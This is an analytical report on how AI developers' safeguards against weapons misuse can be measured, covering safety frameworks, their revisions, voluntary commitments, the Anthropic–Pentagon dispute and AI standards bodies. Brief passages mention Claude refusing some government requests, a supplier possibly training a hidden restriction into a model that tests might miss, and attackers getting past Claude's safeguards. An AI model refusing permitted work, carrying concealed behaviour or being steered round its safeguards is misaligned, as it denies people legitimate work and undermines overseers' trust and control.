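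A threshold notice hurts a company's business only because of the safeguards that come with it. Without them, the notice may be good advertising, since customers learn from it that the model is powerful. OpenAI once announced that it could not rule out that a model had "critical" cyber capabilities, the top level in its framework, and said it was sharing this to be transparent. A company that mainly wanted to impress investors might have published the same notice, but it would be slower to block its own customers.

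The value of outside testing depends on how much the testers could see and what they may publish. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names two organisations that tested the model before release, Frontier Design and METR. This shows that testing took place, but an analyst also needs the testers' own account. Even a thorough test cannot certify a model as safe, as the UK AI Security Institute has acknowledged. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) relays researcher Luca Righetti's argument that such tests are more informative when a model does badly. A model that cannot answer questions about dangerous biology is probably safe in that respect, but one that can may still be unable to help a novice build a weapon. Researchers have begun to test this in laboratory trials.

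### How a framework works

Under a frontier safety framework, a company tests its most capable models and adds safeguards to any that reach a threshold it has set. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have broadly similar rules on biological and chemical weapons.

| Framework | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use known weapons | Replaces the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon |
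| OpenAI, April 2025 | Gives novices meaningful help to create known threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a threat without human help |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to add severe expected harm | None |

The companies set different requirements at these thresholds. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk before the company deploys a model at the lower level, "High". At the higher level, "Critical", it also requires safeguards during development. Google DeepMind sets an early-warning alert below its threshold. If a model reaches the threshold, staff must write a safety case (a structured argument that the risk is acceptable), and an internal body must approve it before general release.

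Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists the protections for its lower threshold, including classifiers (programs that block dangerous questions and answers), exemptions for trusted users, rewards for people who find ways around the safeguards, and security against theft of the model.

All three companies first applied such rules to a biological threshold in 2025, within about three months of one another. Anthropic's *System card* for Claude Opus 4 explained in May that the company could not rule out dangerous help from Opus 4, so it released the model with the stronger safeguards. As a precaution, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High in July. In August Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the company's early-warning alert. The similar conclusions of three competitors are some evidence that the thresholds track a real capability, though the later two would have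 known about the earlier announcements.

Words such as "meaningful" and "significantly" leave a lot to judgement. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique posted online, argues that the High threshold does not make clear whether a model must help 0.01% of novices or all of them. Anthropic's higher threshold is more exact. It covers a model that would let a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities do work that otherwise requires one of perhaps a few hundred specialists. The weapon would have to be capable of harm at least comparable to that of COVID-19.

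The threshold also uses a fixed baseline of a world with only the best AI models of 2023. OpenAI compares its models with the tools available in 2021. A fixed date matters because a company that compared each model only with the previous one might find a small, acceptable increase every time, even as the total grew.

Anthropic separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and the two differ considerably at the higher threshold. It recommends protection that even well-resourced attackers could not reliably defeat. That would probably require security at roughly level 4 on a scale from the research organisation RAND, which is meant to stop most operations by the best state hackers. Anthropic itself plans to extend its existing protections to more kinds of request and to advise policymakers on early detection.

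Anthropic must commission an outside review only if a model can largely automate AI research and the company has removed important information from its public report. A model that could replace weapons experts would not by itself trigger a review. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, can request one at any time.

### Claude Mythos 5.2, from test to decision

Anthropic calls its two thresholds CB-1 and CB-2. Its 2026 decisions on CB-2 still required considerable judgement after testing. In June it concluded that Claude Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2, but described this as "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. On 1 September it reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty". Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported that the model performed much like Mythos 5.1 and had several of the same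 weaknesses that had led Anthropic to rule out CB-2.

The next model, Mythos 5.2, was released on 9 November. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results of an exercise in which people worked with the model on a problem involving either bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) or rare earths. Both problems were presumably harmless stand-ins for weapons work.

| Measure | Result |
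|---|---|
| Bacteriophage participants who said they could not have finished in 16 hours without the model | 13 of 16 |
| Rare-earth participants who said the same | 14 of 16 |
| Graders' estimate of the time needed to reproduce the work without the model | 15 working days, against 8.4 for Opus 5.5 |
| Highest feasibility score for any report so far | 3 out of 10 |

The first three results suggested that Mythos 5.2 was a very useful assistant, and the estimated time saved had grown by almost 80% since Opus 5.5. The low feasibility score and the graders' comments suggested otherwise. The graders noted that the model cited papers of only superficial relevance and overestimated how new its ideas were. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2.

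Zvi Mowshowitz, an independent commentator, agreed with the decision but asked what result would have changed it. Anthropic had not published such a threshold, so a critic cannot show that it broke its own rule. Mowshowitz also doubted that a series of small improvements, each judged acceptable, would give advance warning of a sudden jump. Anthropic's defence dates from its 2024 revision, when it dropped tests fixed in advance because they might miss new risks or raise alarms too early. A published threshold would also tempt developers to train for the test. Publishing an approximate range before each round of testing would reduce both problems without removing them.

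*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside analysis of the public evidence, found that the risk determination for Mythos 5.1 rested mostly on exercises with people. These exercises are more realistic than automated tests but slow, and Anthropic released four of these models between June and November. To the reviewers' knowledge, the newest automated test for CB-2 was from May.

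The safeguards depended less on the threshold than the framework implies. Anthropic sells one underlying model as two products, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anyone can use Fable, which has strong biology safeguards, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos. Anthropic had introduced expanded safeguards with Fable 5 in June, although it judged that the model fell short of CB-2. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* proposes making such decisions more predictable by adding warning levels between the thresholds, based on which obstacles to building a weapon a model removes. An index that counted only crossed thresholds would have recorded no change in June, even though the model's users met a much stricter filter.

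### Rules that loosen and tighten

Companies can rewrite frameworks whenever they like. Anthropic keeps a public log of changes, which makes its framework the easiest to follow.

| Date | Change at Anthropic | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Full tests every six months instead of three | Looser |
| March 2025 | New threshold for help to state weapons programmes | Tighter |
| May 2025 | Security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders | Looser |
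| February 2026 | Holding back an unsafe model depends partly on competitors | Looser |
| February 2026 | Regular public reports on risk | Tighter |
| April 2026 | Trust can request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers | Tighter |
| May 2026 | New wording for the novel-weapons threshold | Disputable |
| July 2026 | Complete risk reports go to at least 200 employees instead of nearly all staff | Looser |

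In its log, Anthropic (2026) makes the unusual admission that it fell short of its first policy in several ways. One round of tests finished three days after the three-month deadline, and some tests left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model. The company judged that the risk was minimal, and then doubled the interval to six months. An insincere company would probably have hidden the delay, so the admission counts in Anthropic's favour. But an analyst who scored only compliance would have recorded an improvement after 2024, because the longer deadline is easier to meet.

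The insider change took effect on 14 May 2025, eight days before Anthropic first applied the security standard. Anthropic argued that the main danger was large numbers of people getting round the safeguards, and that an employee stealing the model would add little to that danger. That may be right, but a company that changes a requirement days before having to meet it can expect suspicion.

The largest change came in February 2026, when Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. Under the 2025 version, the company could deploy a model only if the model was well short of the threshold or the required safeguards were in place. Anthropic now argues that a careful company that stops alone leaves AI development to careless ones, and it promises to delay only in certain circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that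 the rewrite broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. The rewrite only partly removed the commitments on weapons. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, notes that the company still promises to keep its existing protections at the biological and chemical thresholds whatever competitors do.

*OpenAI may 'adjust' its safeguards if rivals release 'high-risk' AI* (2025) reports that OpenAI reserved the right to change its safety requirements if a competitor released a dangerous system without similar protections. In the same revision, OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons from the risks it tracks with thresholds to a list of research subjects.

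The May 2026 rewording is the hardest change to score. Anthropic's 2025 threshold covered models that could "substantially uplift the development capabilities of moderately resourced state programs". Since May 2026, a model has had to "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. The next month, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". The model did not cross the new threshold, though it might well have crossed the 2025 one. Anthropic says the new wording fits the danger better, and losing a scarce expert may indeed be what stops most programmes. Comparisons of models over time should still apply one version of the wording to all of them.

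Companies also adjust safeguards without changing the framework. According to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic cut the number of biology requests that Fable 5 blocked by about 85% in August to reduce false alarms, while continuing to bar work such as virology and toxicology. Whether this added risk depends on which blocks were removed, which the 85% figure doesn't show. For example, if 1,000 blocked requests included five dangerous ones, removing 850 blocks from harmless requests would leave all five blocked, but removing 850 at random would let through about four.

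### Whether companies keep their word

In July 2023, seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments at the White House, including to test their models for biological and cyber risks and to protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Nine more companies joined later. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Jennifer Wang and colleagues (2025) used public evidence to score all 16 companies against a detailed rubric based on the commitments. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, and the average was 53%. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

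The low security score is hard to interpret because Wang's team could see only what companies disclosed, and companies have good reasons not to describe their security measures in public. A score of zero means that outsiders have no evidence of security, which is a problem in itself, but it does not show that a company broke its commitment.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Four more joined later. The commitment was easy to check because it specified a document and a deadline. METR counted 12 published frameworks by March 2025. The eight companies that had not published one included Mistral, Samsung and Zhipu.

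A company can publish a weak framework. Lily Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI graded the 12 frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%, so much of the gap comes from things that no company does. Almost none set a numerical limit on acceptable risk. The scores cover only the written frameworks, not whether employees follow them.

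The Seoul signatories also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. Anthropic signed, and its 2026 policy is hard to reconcile with that promise. A tracker that only recorded whether companies had published frameworks would have missed this, because Anthropic had a framework in force throughout.

The Future of Life Institute, which also campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, publishes an *AI Safety Index*. For the December 2025 edition, a panel of outside experts graded eight companies on 35 indicators. Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+, Google DeepMind got a C, and the other five, including Meta, xAI and DeepSeek, got a D or D−. The panel used public documents and companies' answers to a questionnaire, but it could not inspect the companies or verify what they wrote. The institute favours stricter regulation, so low grades support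 its case, though it does not assign them itself.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind did well in most of these comparisons. The agreement among the comparisons is weaker confirmation than it seems, because the graders used many of the same documents. Companies that publish a lot also give graders more to reward. These companies may be more careful too, but testing that would require a measure of harm from outside the companies.

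### The chemical industry's experiment

After a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, chemical companies feared strict new laws. In 1988 the American chemical industry's trade association required companies, as a condition of membership, to follow its Responsible Care code on safety, pollution and contact with local residents. For years nobody outside the companies checked whether they complied, and the association did not expel those that failed to.

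American law required factories to report their toxic emissions. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000) used these reports to compare members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme, with other chemical companies from 1987 to 1996. Companies with higher emissions than others in their line of business were more likely to join. Members then reduced their emissions more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit penalties.

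In 2003 Lenox and Jennifer Nash compared four trade association programmes and found that heavier polluters tended to join programmes without real penalties, while a forestry programme that threatened to expel offenders attracted cleaner companies.

In later research, Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger corrected for the kinds of companies that join and estimated in 2013 that members' plants produced about 16% more pollution, weighted by toxicity, than comparable plants. In a companion study, they found that membership reduced accidents by about 69%. The code may have worked best where companies already had a strong interest in following it, since an explosion destroys the company's own plant while neighbours bear most of the harm from slow pollution.

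If AI companies behave similarly, they will work hardest to prevent misuse that would be traced back to their models, such as a widely reported attack, and less hard to prevent help that leaves no trace. One company's misconduct is easier to notice among a few leading AI developers than among hundreds of chemical companies. But governments have no reports on AI misuse equivalent to the emissions reports that King and Lenox needed to show that the programme was failing.

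### Silent companies

Counts of frameworks and average scores usually include only companies that publish something. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of the most important makers of open-weight models, did not sign the Seoul commitments, so they cannot be counted as breaking them. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, and users can remove its safeguards. The developer cannot see what these users ask or close their accounts, so it may have no misuse to report simply because it has no way of finding any.

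Leaving out companies that publish nothing about their safeguards can hide most of what an analyst wants to know. Suppose six of ten developers publish enough to be scored and average 60%, and the other four publish nothing. The average for all ten could be anywhere from 36%, if the other four deserve zero, to 76%, if they deserve full marks, and an index should report that range. Some companies may have good safeguards that they don't disclose. But a user who wants help with a weapon will look for the model with the weakest safeguards that is still capable enough to help, so the worst score among the most capable models matters more than the average.

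### Reading misuse reports

The number of misuse cases that a company reports depends on its detection as well as on its users. In simple terms

R = M × d

where R is the number of cases that a company finds, M the number that occur and d the share that it detects. Companies publish some version of R, though usually as selected stories, and outsiders know neither M nor d.

A company could estimate its detection rate, d, by hiring testers to open accounts and imitate misusers. Suppose it caught 10% of these test accounts one year and 20% the next, while the number of real cases it caught rose from 20 to 40. Its estimate of actual misuse would be 200 cases in both years, and the apparent doubling would be entirely due to better detection. The method works only if the testers behave like real misusers, who may be more patient and careful.

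Individual cases are often better evidence than totals. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-backed group had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, and that the model had carried out most of the work. An insincere company would have had reasons to keep quiet, since the attackers had got round its safeguards. But the report also advertised the model's capabilities, and security researchers complained that it left out the technical traces other defenders needed to check the account or look for the same attackers. Security firms normally publish such traces.

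### The case for publishing

Companies reply that publication invites scrutiny, and events in 2026 support this. Mowshowitz could question the decision on Mythos 5.2 because Anthropic had published the test results, and the Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of breaking its framework because OpenAI had adopted one. Critics have much less to quote when a developer publishes nothing, so scoring systems that punish every admitted failure will discourage disclosure.

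Another argument for published frameworks is that they set a minimum standard for the industry. Anthropic wrote in 2024 that it had hoped to offer an example for others, and most of the large American developers had a framework within a year. Lawmakers in California and Brussels then turned parts of this voluntary practice into legal duties. However, Anthropic and OpenAI now make some safeguards depend on what competitors do, so the minimum can fall if one capable developer ignores it.

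The new laws also make publishing a framework weaker evidence of a company's intentions. When publication was voluntary, it revealed something about them. A large developer in California now has to publish a framework whether or not it cares about weapons misuse, so having one is almost no evidence that it does. Promises beyond the legal minimum are more informative. OpenAI (2026) has made these easier to find by publishing a separate document on its legal obligations, while its older framework also covers practices that no law requires. If OpenAI drops any of those practices, that will be better evidence of its priorities than the existence of either document.

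## Company announcements on military use

A company that stops private users from working on weapons may still sell its models to an army. Armies mostly use these models lawfully, so filters and account bans meant for criminals are weak evidence about such sales. The limits a company sets for government customers, and whether it keeps them when a customer objects, are more useful indicators.

### From pledges to contracts

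Signatories of the Future of Life Institute's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* (2018) promised to "neither participate in nor support" developing, making, trading or using lethal autonomous weapons. The pledge launched that July with signatures from over 160 organisations and 2,400 people, including Google DeepMind, its chief executive Demis Hassabis, and Elon Musk. Signing had little practical consequence for most of them, because they had no customer for such weapons and nobody would check whether they complied.

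In 2018, after thousands of employees protested against Google's work on Maven, then a Pentagon project for analysing drone video, the company decided not to renew the contract and published principles that ruled out weapons work. The project continued, and Palantir, a data analysis company, later became its main contractor.

In October 2022 six robot makers, including Boston Dynamics and the Chinese firm Unitree, promised in an open letter not to weaponise their general-purpose robots or help others to do so. Ghost Robotics, which had exhibited a robot dog carrying another firm's rifle a year earlier, did not sign.

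The large AI developers then began to loosen their rules. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, “war”?*, describe three changes:

| Date | Company | Earlier limit | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | OpenAI | No weapons and no other "military and warfare" uses | Kept the ban on weapons and dropped the rest |
| November 2024 | Meta | No use of its Llama models for "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications" | Kept the wording but gave US defence agencies access through partners |
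| February 2025 | Google | No technology meant "to directly facilitate injury to people", and no surveillance that breaks international norms | Removed both limits |

Meta's change is the easiest to miss, because a tracker that compares versions of a policy would show the same ban before and after. OpenAI's remaining ban, on weapons, also needs interpretation. In December 2024 the company agreed to work on air defence with Anduril, a weapons maker. Whether that work breaks the ban depends on whether software that helps to shoot down a drone counts as part of a weapon.

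Hassabis, who had signed the 2018 pledge, co-wrote Google's announcement. It argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments that share their values should work together on national security. This position does not contradict the pledge, which covers only autonomous weapons, but Google's principles no longer prohibit building them.

By July 2025 the Pentagon had signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Musk's company xAI.

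### Two limits and a deadline

Anthropic's agreement led to the most public test so far of a supplier's limits on military use. According to the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), military users of Claude already had looser rules than the public. They could use it for offensive cyber operations, for example, but not for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

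In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to remove most but not those two. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war (the administration's title for the defence secretary), ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every AI contract. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept. He said that if the company refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that lets the Pentagon shut a supplier out of sensitive computer systems. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits.

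Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth announced the designation the same day and told military contractors to end all business with the company, then signed the formal determination on 3 March. But on 4 March, Emil Michael, the Pentagon official negotiating with Amodei, sent him new contract language and wrote that "we are very close here".

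The government mainly argues that an army cannot depend on a supplier that decides which lawful operations its product will support. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, which backed the government in court, objected to a supplier's "private veto over lawful operations" and argued that people accountable to voters should set the terms of war. The government also pointed out that, in practice, Claude had refused some requests from government users and an Anthropic executive had questioned the model's use in a military operation abroad.

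Amodei argued to the Pentagon that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. According to Anthropic, the refused requests came from a health agency using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Amodei had confirmed that the company did not object to the operation.

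The government's argument is a good reason to buy from another supplier, which the Californian court agreed the Pentagon was free to do, but a weaker reason to treat Anthropic as a potential saboteur. Once a model is running on military systems, Anthropic cannot see the prompts, change the model or switch it off. It could still train a hidden restriction into a future model before delivery, and the Pentagon's tests might not find it. But the same is true of any supplier, and the government conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than other models whose inner workings are opaque.

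### Conflicting rulings

Anthropic sued twice because the Pentagon had relied on two supply-chain laws. According to Lawfare, only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, can hear claims under one of them. A California court ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. The D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the government on 25 September in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

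| | California, August | D.C. Circuit, September |
|---|---|---|
| Whose interference the law covers | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic for criticising it in public | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Chance to respond | Anthropic should have had one beforehand | Anthropic had a fair one afterwards |
| Outcome | Designation unlawful | Exclusion lawful |

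The different definitions explain some of the conflict, since a court could find that Anthropic is a person but not an adversary. They do not explain why the courts disagree about motive, because both were judging the same officials' conduct in the same few weeks. That disagreement matters to other suppliers. If the Californian court is right, a company that refuses quietly might lose only the contract. On the D.C. Circuit's reading, refusing is enough to justify exclusion, however politely the refusal is worded.

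MeriTalk reported that preliminary rulings in the spring had already shut Anthropic out of Pentagon contracts but left it free to work with other agencies. The later rulings left much the same split. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's argument that the September decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. The exclusion was still in place in late November.

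### What a refusal reveals

Anthropic's refusal was a costly signal. The Pentagon cancelled Anthropic's contracts, according to an April court order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation of Claude* (2026). Anthropic told the Californian court that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". It had an interest in giving a high estimate, and a March injunction blocked many of the measures. But Hegseth had named the penalty before Anthropic answered, so the company knew roughly what it was risking.

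Refusing to drop limits on military use under threat is much stronger evidence that a company sincerely opposes autonomous weapons than signing a pledge, as some invented figures illustrate. Suppose 90% of sincere companies would sign a pledge against these weapons, and so would 60% of the others. The likelihood ratio for a signature is 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5. Now suppose that, under a threat like Hegseth's, 40% of the sincere companies would keep their limits and only 4% of the others would, perhaps for the publicity. The ratio for a refusal is then 0.40 / 0.04 = 10. Giving in is evidence against sincerity, but it is weaker, with a ratio of 0.60 / 0.96, or about 0.63, because most sincere companies would give in too.

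A company's refusal is evidence only about the uses it refuses, and Anthropic accepted much other military work. Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026), a BBC report, describes how the Pentagon used Claude to analyse intelligence through Maven, which had by then become a targeting system. Claude was reportedly also used in the 2026 war with Iran. Neither of Anthropic's limits ruled out AI-assisted targeting in which a person makes the decision. Amodei objected to autonomous warfare partly on grounds of reliability, so the company could also drop that limit without contradicting itself if its models became more reliable.

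### When a rival takes the work

The refusal seems to have had little lasting effect on what the Pentagon can do. In September, Michael estimated that about 90% of the Pentagon's classified work with Claude had moved to other companies' models (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Maven had switched months earlier. Michael said its users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found xAI's Grok faster than both. In October, Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said that Claude had "already been replaced", with no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*).

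Michael and Sankar both had reasons to play down the disruption. One official told Vincent that a task that takes 20 minutes with Claude at home would take four hours on government systems, but blamed missing features in the Pentagon's unclassified AI platform, such as the ability to build agents, more than the models on it. There is therefore fairly good evidence that rival models can do Claude's former work, but it does not show that the Pentagon has used them for autonomous warfare or mass surveillance, the two uses Anthropic had ruled out.

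Musk signed the 2018 pledge, which covers only autonomous weapons, and his company's model now runs on Maven. If people approve Maven's targets, Maven is not an autonomous weapon and Musk has arguably kept the pledge.

A limit restrains the customer only if every capable supplier keeps it. If each of n suppliers would independently refuse with probability r, the chance that all of them refuse is

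r^n

If each of the four companies that held agreements in 2025 had an 80% chance of refusing, which is a generous estimate, the chance that all four would refuse is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. This assumes that they decide independently, which they do not. Rivals might follow a company that refuses and prospers, but in 2026 they saw one lose its contracts. Michael also concluded that relying on a single model had been a mistake, and the Pentagon now buys from several companies, so each has less bargaining power.

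The punishment also makes later announcements harder to interpret. Trade associations told the California court that their members feared similar treatment, and 38 employees of AI companies warned that the punishment would discourage professional debate about the technology's risks. A supplier that shares Anthropic's concerns now has a strong reason not to publish them. If fewer companies announce limits on military use after February 2026, the decline may reflect fear of the customer as much as a change in companies' views.

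The policies of the largest AI developers hardly matter for some weapons. The makers of the Zaporizhzhia drones, for example, did not need a contract with OpenAI or Anthropic.

### What contract records add

Contract records are a partial check on announcements. When the Pentagon signed its agreement with OpenAI in June 2025, its contract notice gave a value of $200 million but committed only about $2 million at the start, so adding up headline values would have overstated the initial commitment a hundredfold. The notice described the work as prototypes for "warfighting" as well as office tasks, while OpenAI's announcement gave examples such as health care for service members and cyber defence. Both descriptions can be accurate, but the announcement alone gave a much milder impression of the deal.

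Public federal contract records have large gaps. They leave out classified contracts and show the Pentagon's other contracts only after 90 days. Spending on a model may also appear under another company's name. The Pentagon used Claude through partners' platforms, so a search for "Anthropic" would miss payments to a partner. Most importantly, the records give amounts, dates and a short description of the work, but not the terms of use.

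The lawsuits revealed more about those terms than either source. An analyst could not have learned exactly what military customers were allowed to do from Anthropic's public usage policy, because those customers had a separate policy. The court papers described that policy and included emails from the negotiations. No similar record exists for OpenAI, which announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's exclusion. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called the safeguards in that deal "safety theater". He runs a competitor, and outsiders would need the full contract to judge whether he was right.

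Classification can keep even the supplier from knowing whether a customer respects the supplier's limits on use. The government version of Claude recorded a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic could not read the scores. If the Pentagon kept them, a congressional committee could ask for yearly totals, which would reveal little about any single operation.

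## The output of standards bodies

Technical standards are public, while the terms of military AI contracts are often secret, so analysts can list and count the standards. A technical standard is an agreed document on how to make, test, describe or manage something, such as how a company should assess AI risks. Following one is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. Most AI standards concern vocabulary, data and management. Only a few documents deal directly with weapons, and most of those are drafts, guidance or voluntary codes.

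### From proposal to publication

The best-known standards come from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Their members are national standards bodies, and each country has one vote. Their joint committee on AI, SC 42, first met in April 2018. ISO takes each standard through six stages:

| Stage | What happens | Condition for moving on |
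|---|---|---|
| Proposal | National bodies vote for three months on whether to start | A simple majority of the committee's participating members, with at least five offering experts |
| Preparation | A working group writes drafts | Agreement among the experts |
| Committee | National bodies comment on a draft | Consensus on the technical content |
| Enquiry | All ISO members can vote, for three months | Two-thirds of participating members in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes against |
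| Approval | Members hold a final two-month yes-or-no vote | The same as for enquiry |
| Publication | ISO publishes the text | None |

ISO's default route for developing a standard takes up to 36 months and its shortest about nine, according to Standard Norge's *Opplæringstrinn II*, a Norwegian training course for people who work on standards. ISO counts the time from when members approve the project, and can eventually cancel a project that misses its deadlines.

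ISO/IEC 42001, which covers how an organisation manages its AI, took slightly longer than that. The committee set up an advisory group on the subject in October 2019 and approved the project plan a year later, according to the meeting records of its parent committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024). ISO published the standard in December 2023, 38 months after the plan was approved, during which time OpenAI released ChatGPT.

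### Six bodies and their attitude to military use

| Body | Who takes part | Military use |
|---|---|---|
| SC 42 | National standards bodies from around the world | Within its scope, but not a subject of its work |
| JTC 21, the European committee on AI | European national standards bodies | Outside the AI Act, which its main standards support |
| IEEE, an engineers' association | Individual engineers and companies | Within its scope, and a research group has studied it |
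| NIST, the US standards institute | A government agency, with outside comment | Partly outside its mandate on AI misuse |
| NATO | 32 allied governments | Its main subject |
| TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee | Officials, companies and researchers | Mostly left to separate military standards |

Some committees explicitly exclude military applications. ISO's robotics committee covers robotics "excluding toys and military applications", and a draft ISO standard on robot safety leaves out "defence and military" uses. Members of such a committee cannot propose military standards there, so the absence of those standards is no evidence about what the members want.

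SC 42 has no such exclusion, but almost all the bodies it exchanges documents with are civilian. ISO's list of them includes committees on photography, dentistry and escalators, but no defence organisation. The list also omits ISO's biotechnology committee, which wrote the international standard on synthetic genes.

The American standards body, NIST, is hard to follow because its AI centre keeps changing its name. NIST (2025) told its staff and advisers that the commerce secretary had announced plans in June 2025 to turn the centre, originally the US AI Safety Institute, into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence", according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026). NIST's web page for the centre follows the new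 usage and calls it the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

These names are limited evidence of what the bodies work on. The centre has continued to work on weapons misuse, although the word "safety" disappeared from its name in 2025 and none of the five focus areas that NIST (2026) presented for it in March 2026 mentioned the subject. In October the data company Scale AI released DualChem, a set of test questions on whether models help with dangerous chemistry. *Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) describes it as the first benchmark from an agreement that Scale and the centre signed in February 2025. Government specialists helped to decide what it would cover.

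### Counting the standards of SC 42

SC 42's own list shows how little a total can reveal about weapons. In June 2026 ISO listed 43 published documents and 49 in development. Sorting the published ones by title gives this result:

| Main subject | Published documents |
|---|---|
| Data quality and big data | 13 |
| Testing, quality, robustness and safety | 9 |
| Management, governance and life cycle | 7 |
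| Vocabulary, computing methods and use cases | 7 |
| Bias, transparency, and effects on society or the environment | 7 |
| Weapons misuse or military use | 0 |

Titles can omit relevant content, so the scope statements are a useful second check. iTeh's catalogue *ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42* reproduces them, and none mentions weapons or armed forces. The closest is a specification on controllability, which covers the transfer of control between an AI system and a person, including what happens if uncertainty arises during the handover. It applies to government agencies as well as companies, so an army could use it for a drone. On a generous count, one of the 43 is therefore relevant.

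Four of the documents in development may also matter: those on human oversight, red teaming (testing a system by simulated attack), data for incident reports, and the risks of generative AI. Red teaming guidance, for example, would be relevant if it explained how to test whether a model will help someone make nerve agents, but it could equally cover only offensive language and stolen passwords.

The growth in SC 42's output is also misleading. The committee had six published standards in December 2020, according to ISO, and the total had risen sevenfold by June 2026, but none were on weapons. The current total is uncertain. iTeh counted 45 in April, while ISO's page for the committee lists 59 standards that contribute to UN development goals, probably because that figure includes drafts. About a third of the published documents are technical reports, which give information but set no requirements.

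### The documents that deal with weapons

| Document | Subject | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 800-1 | Managing the misuse of powerful general-purpose models | Second draft, January 2025; apparently never finalised |
| NIST SP 2400-801 | Measuring how much AI increases a person's abilities | Draft, open for comment until 22 February 2027 |
| ISO 20688-2 | Production of synthetic genes, including screening of orders | Published in 2024; voluntary |
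| Harmonized Screening Protocol | Screening by members of an industry consortium | Third version, 2024; a condition of membership |
| IEEE framework on human decision-making | Human decisions about autonomous defence systems | Research report, 2024; not a standard |
| NATO certification standard | Responsible use of military AI | Begun in 2023; no public text |
| TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework | AI risks, including weapons misuse | Second version, September 2025; not binding |

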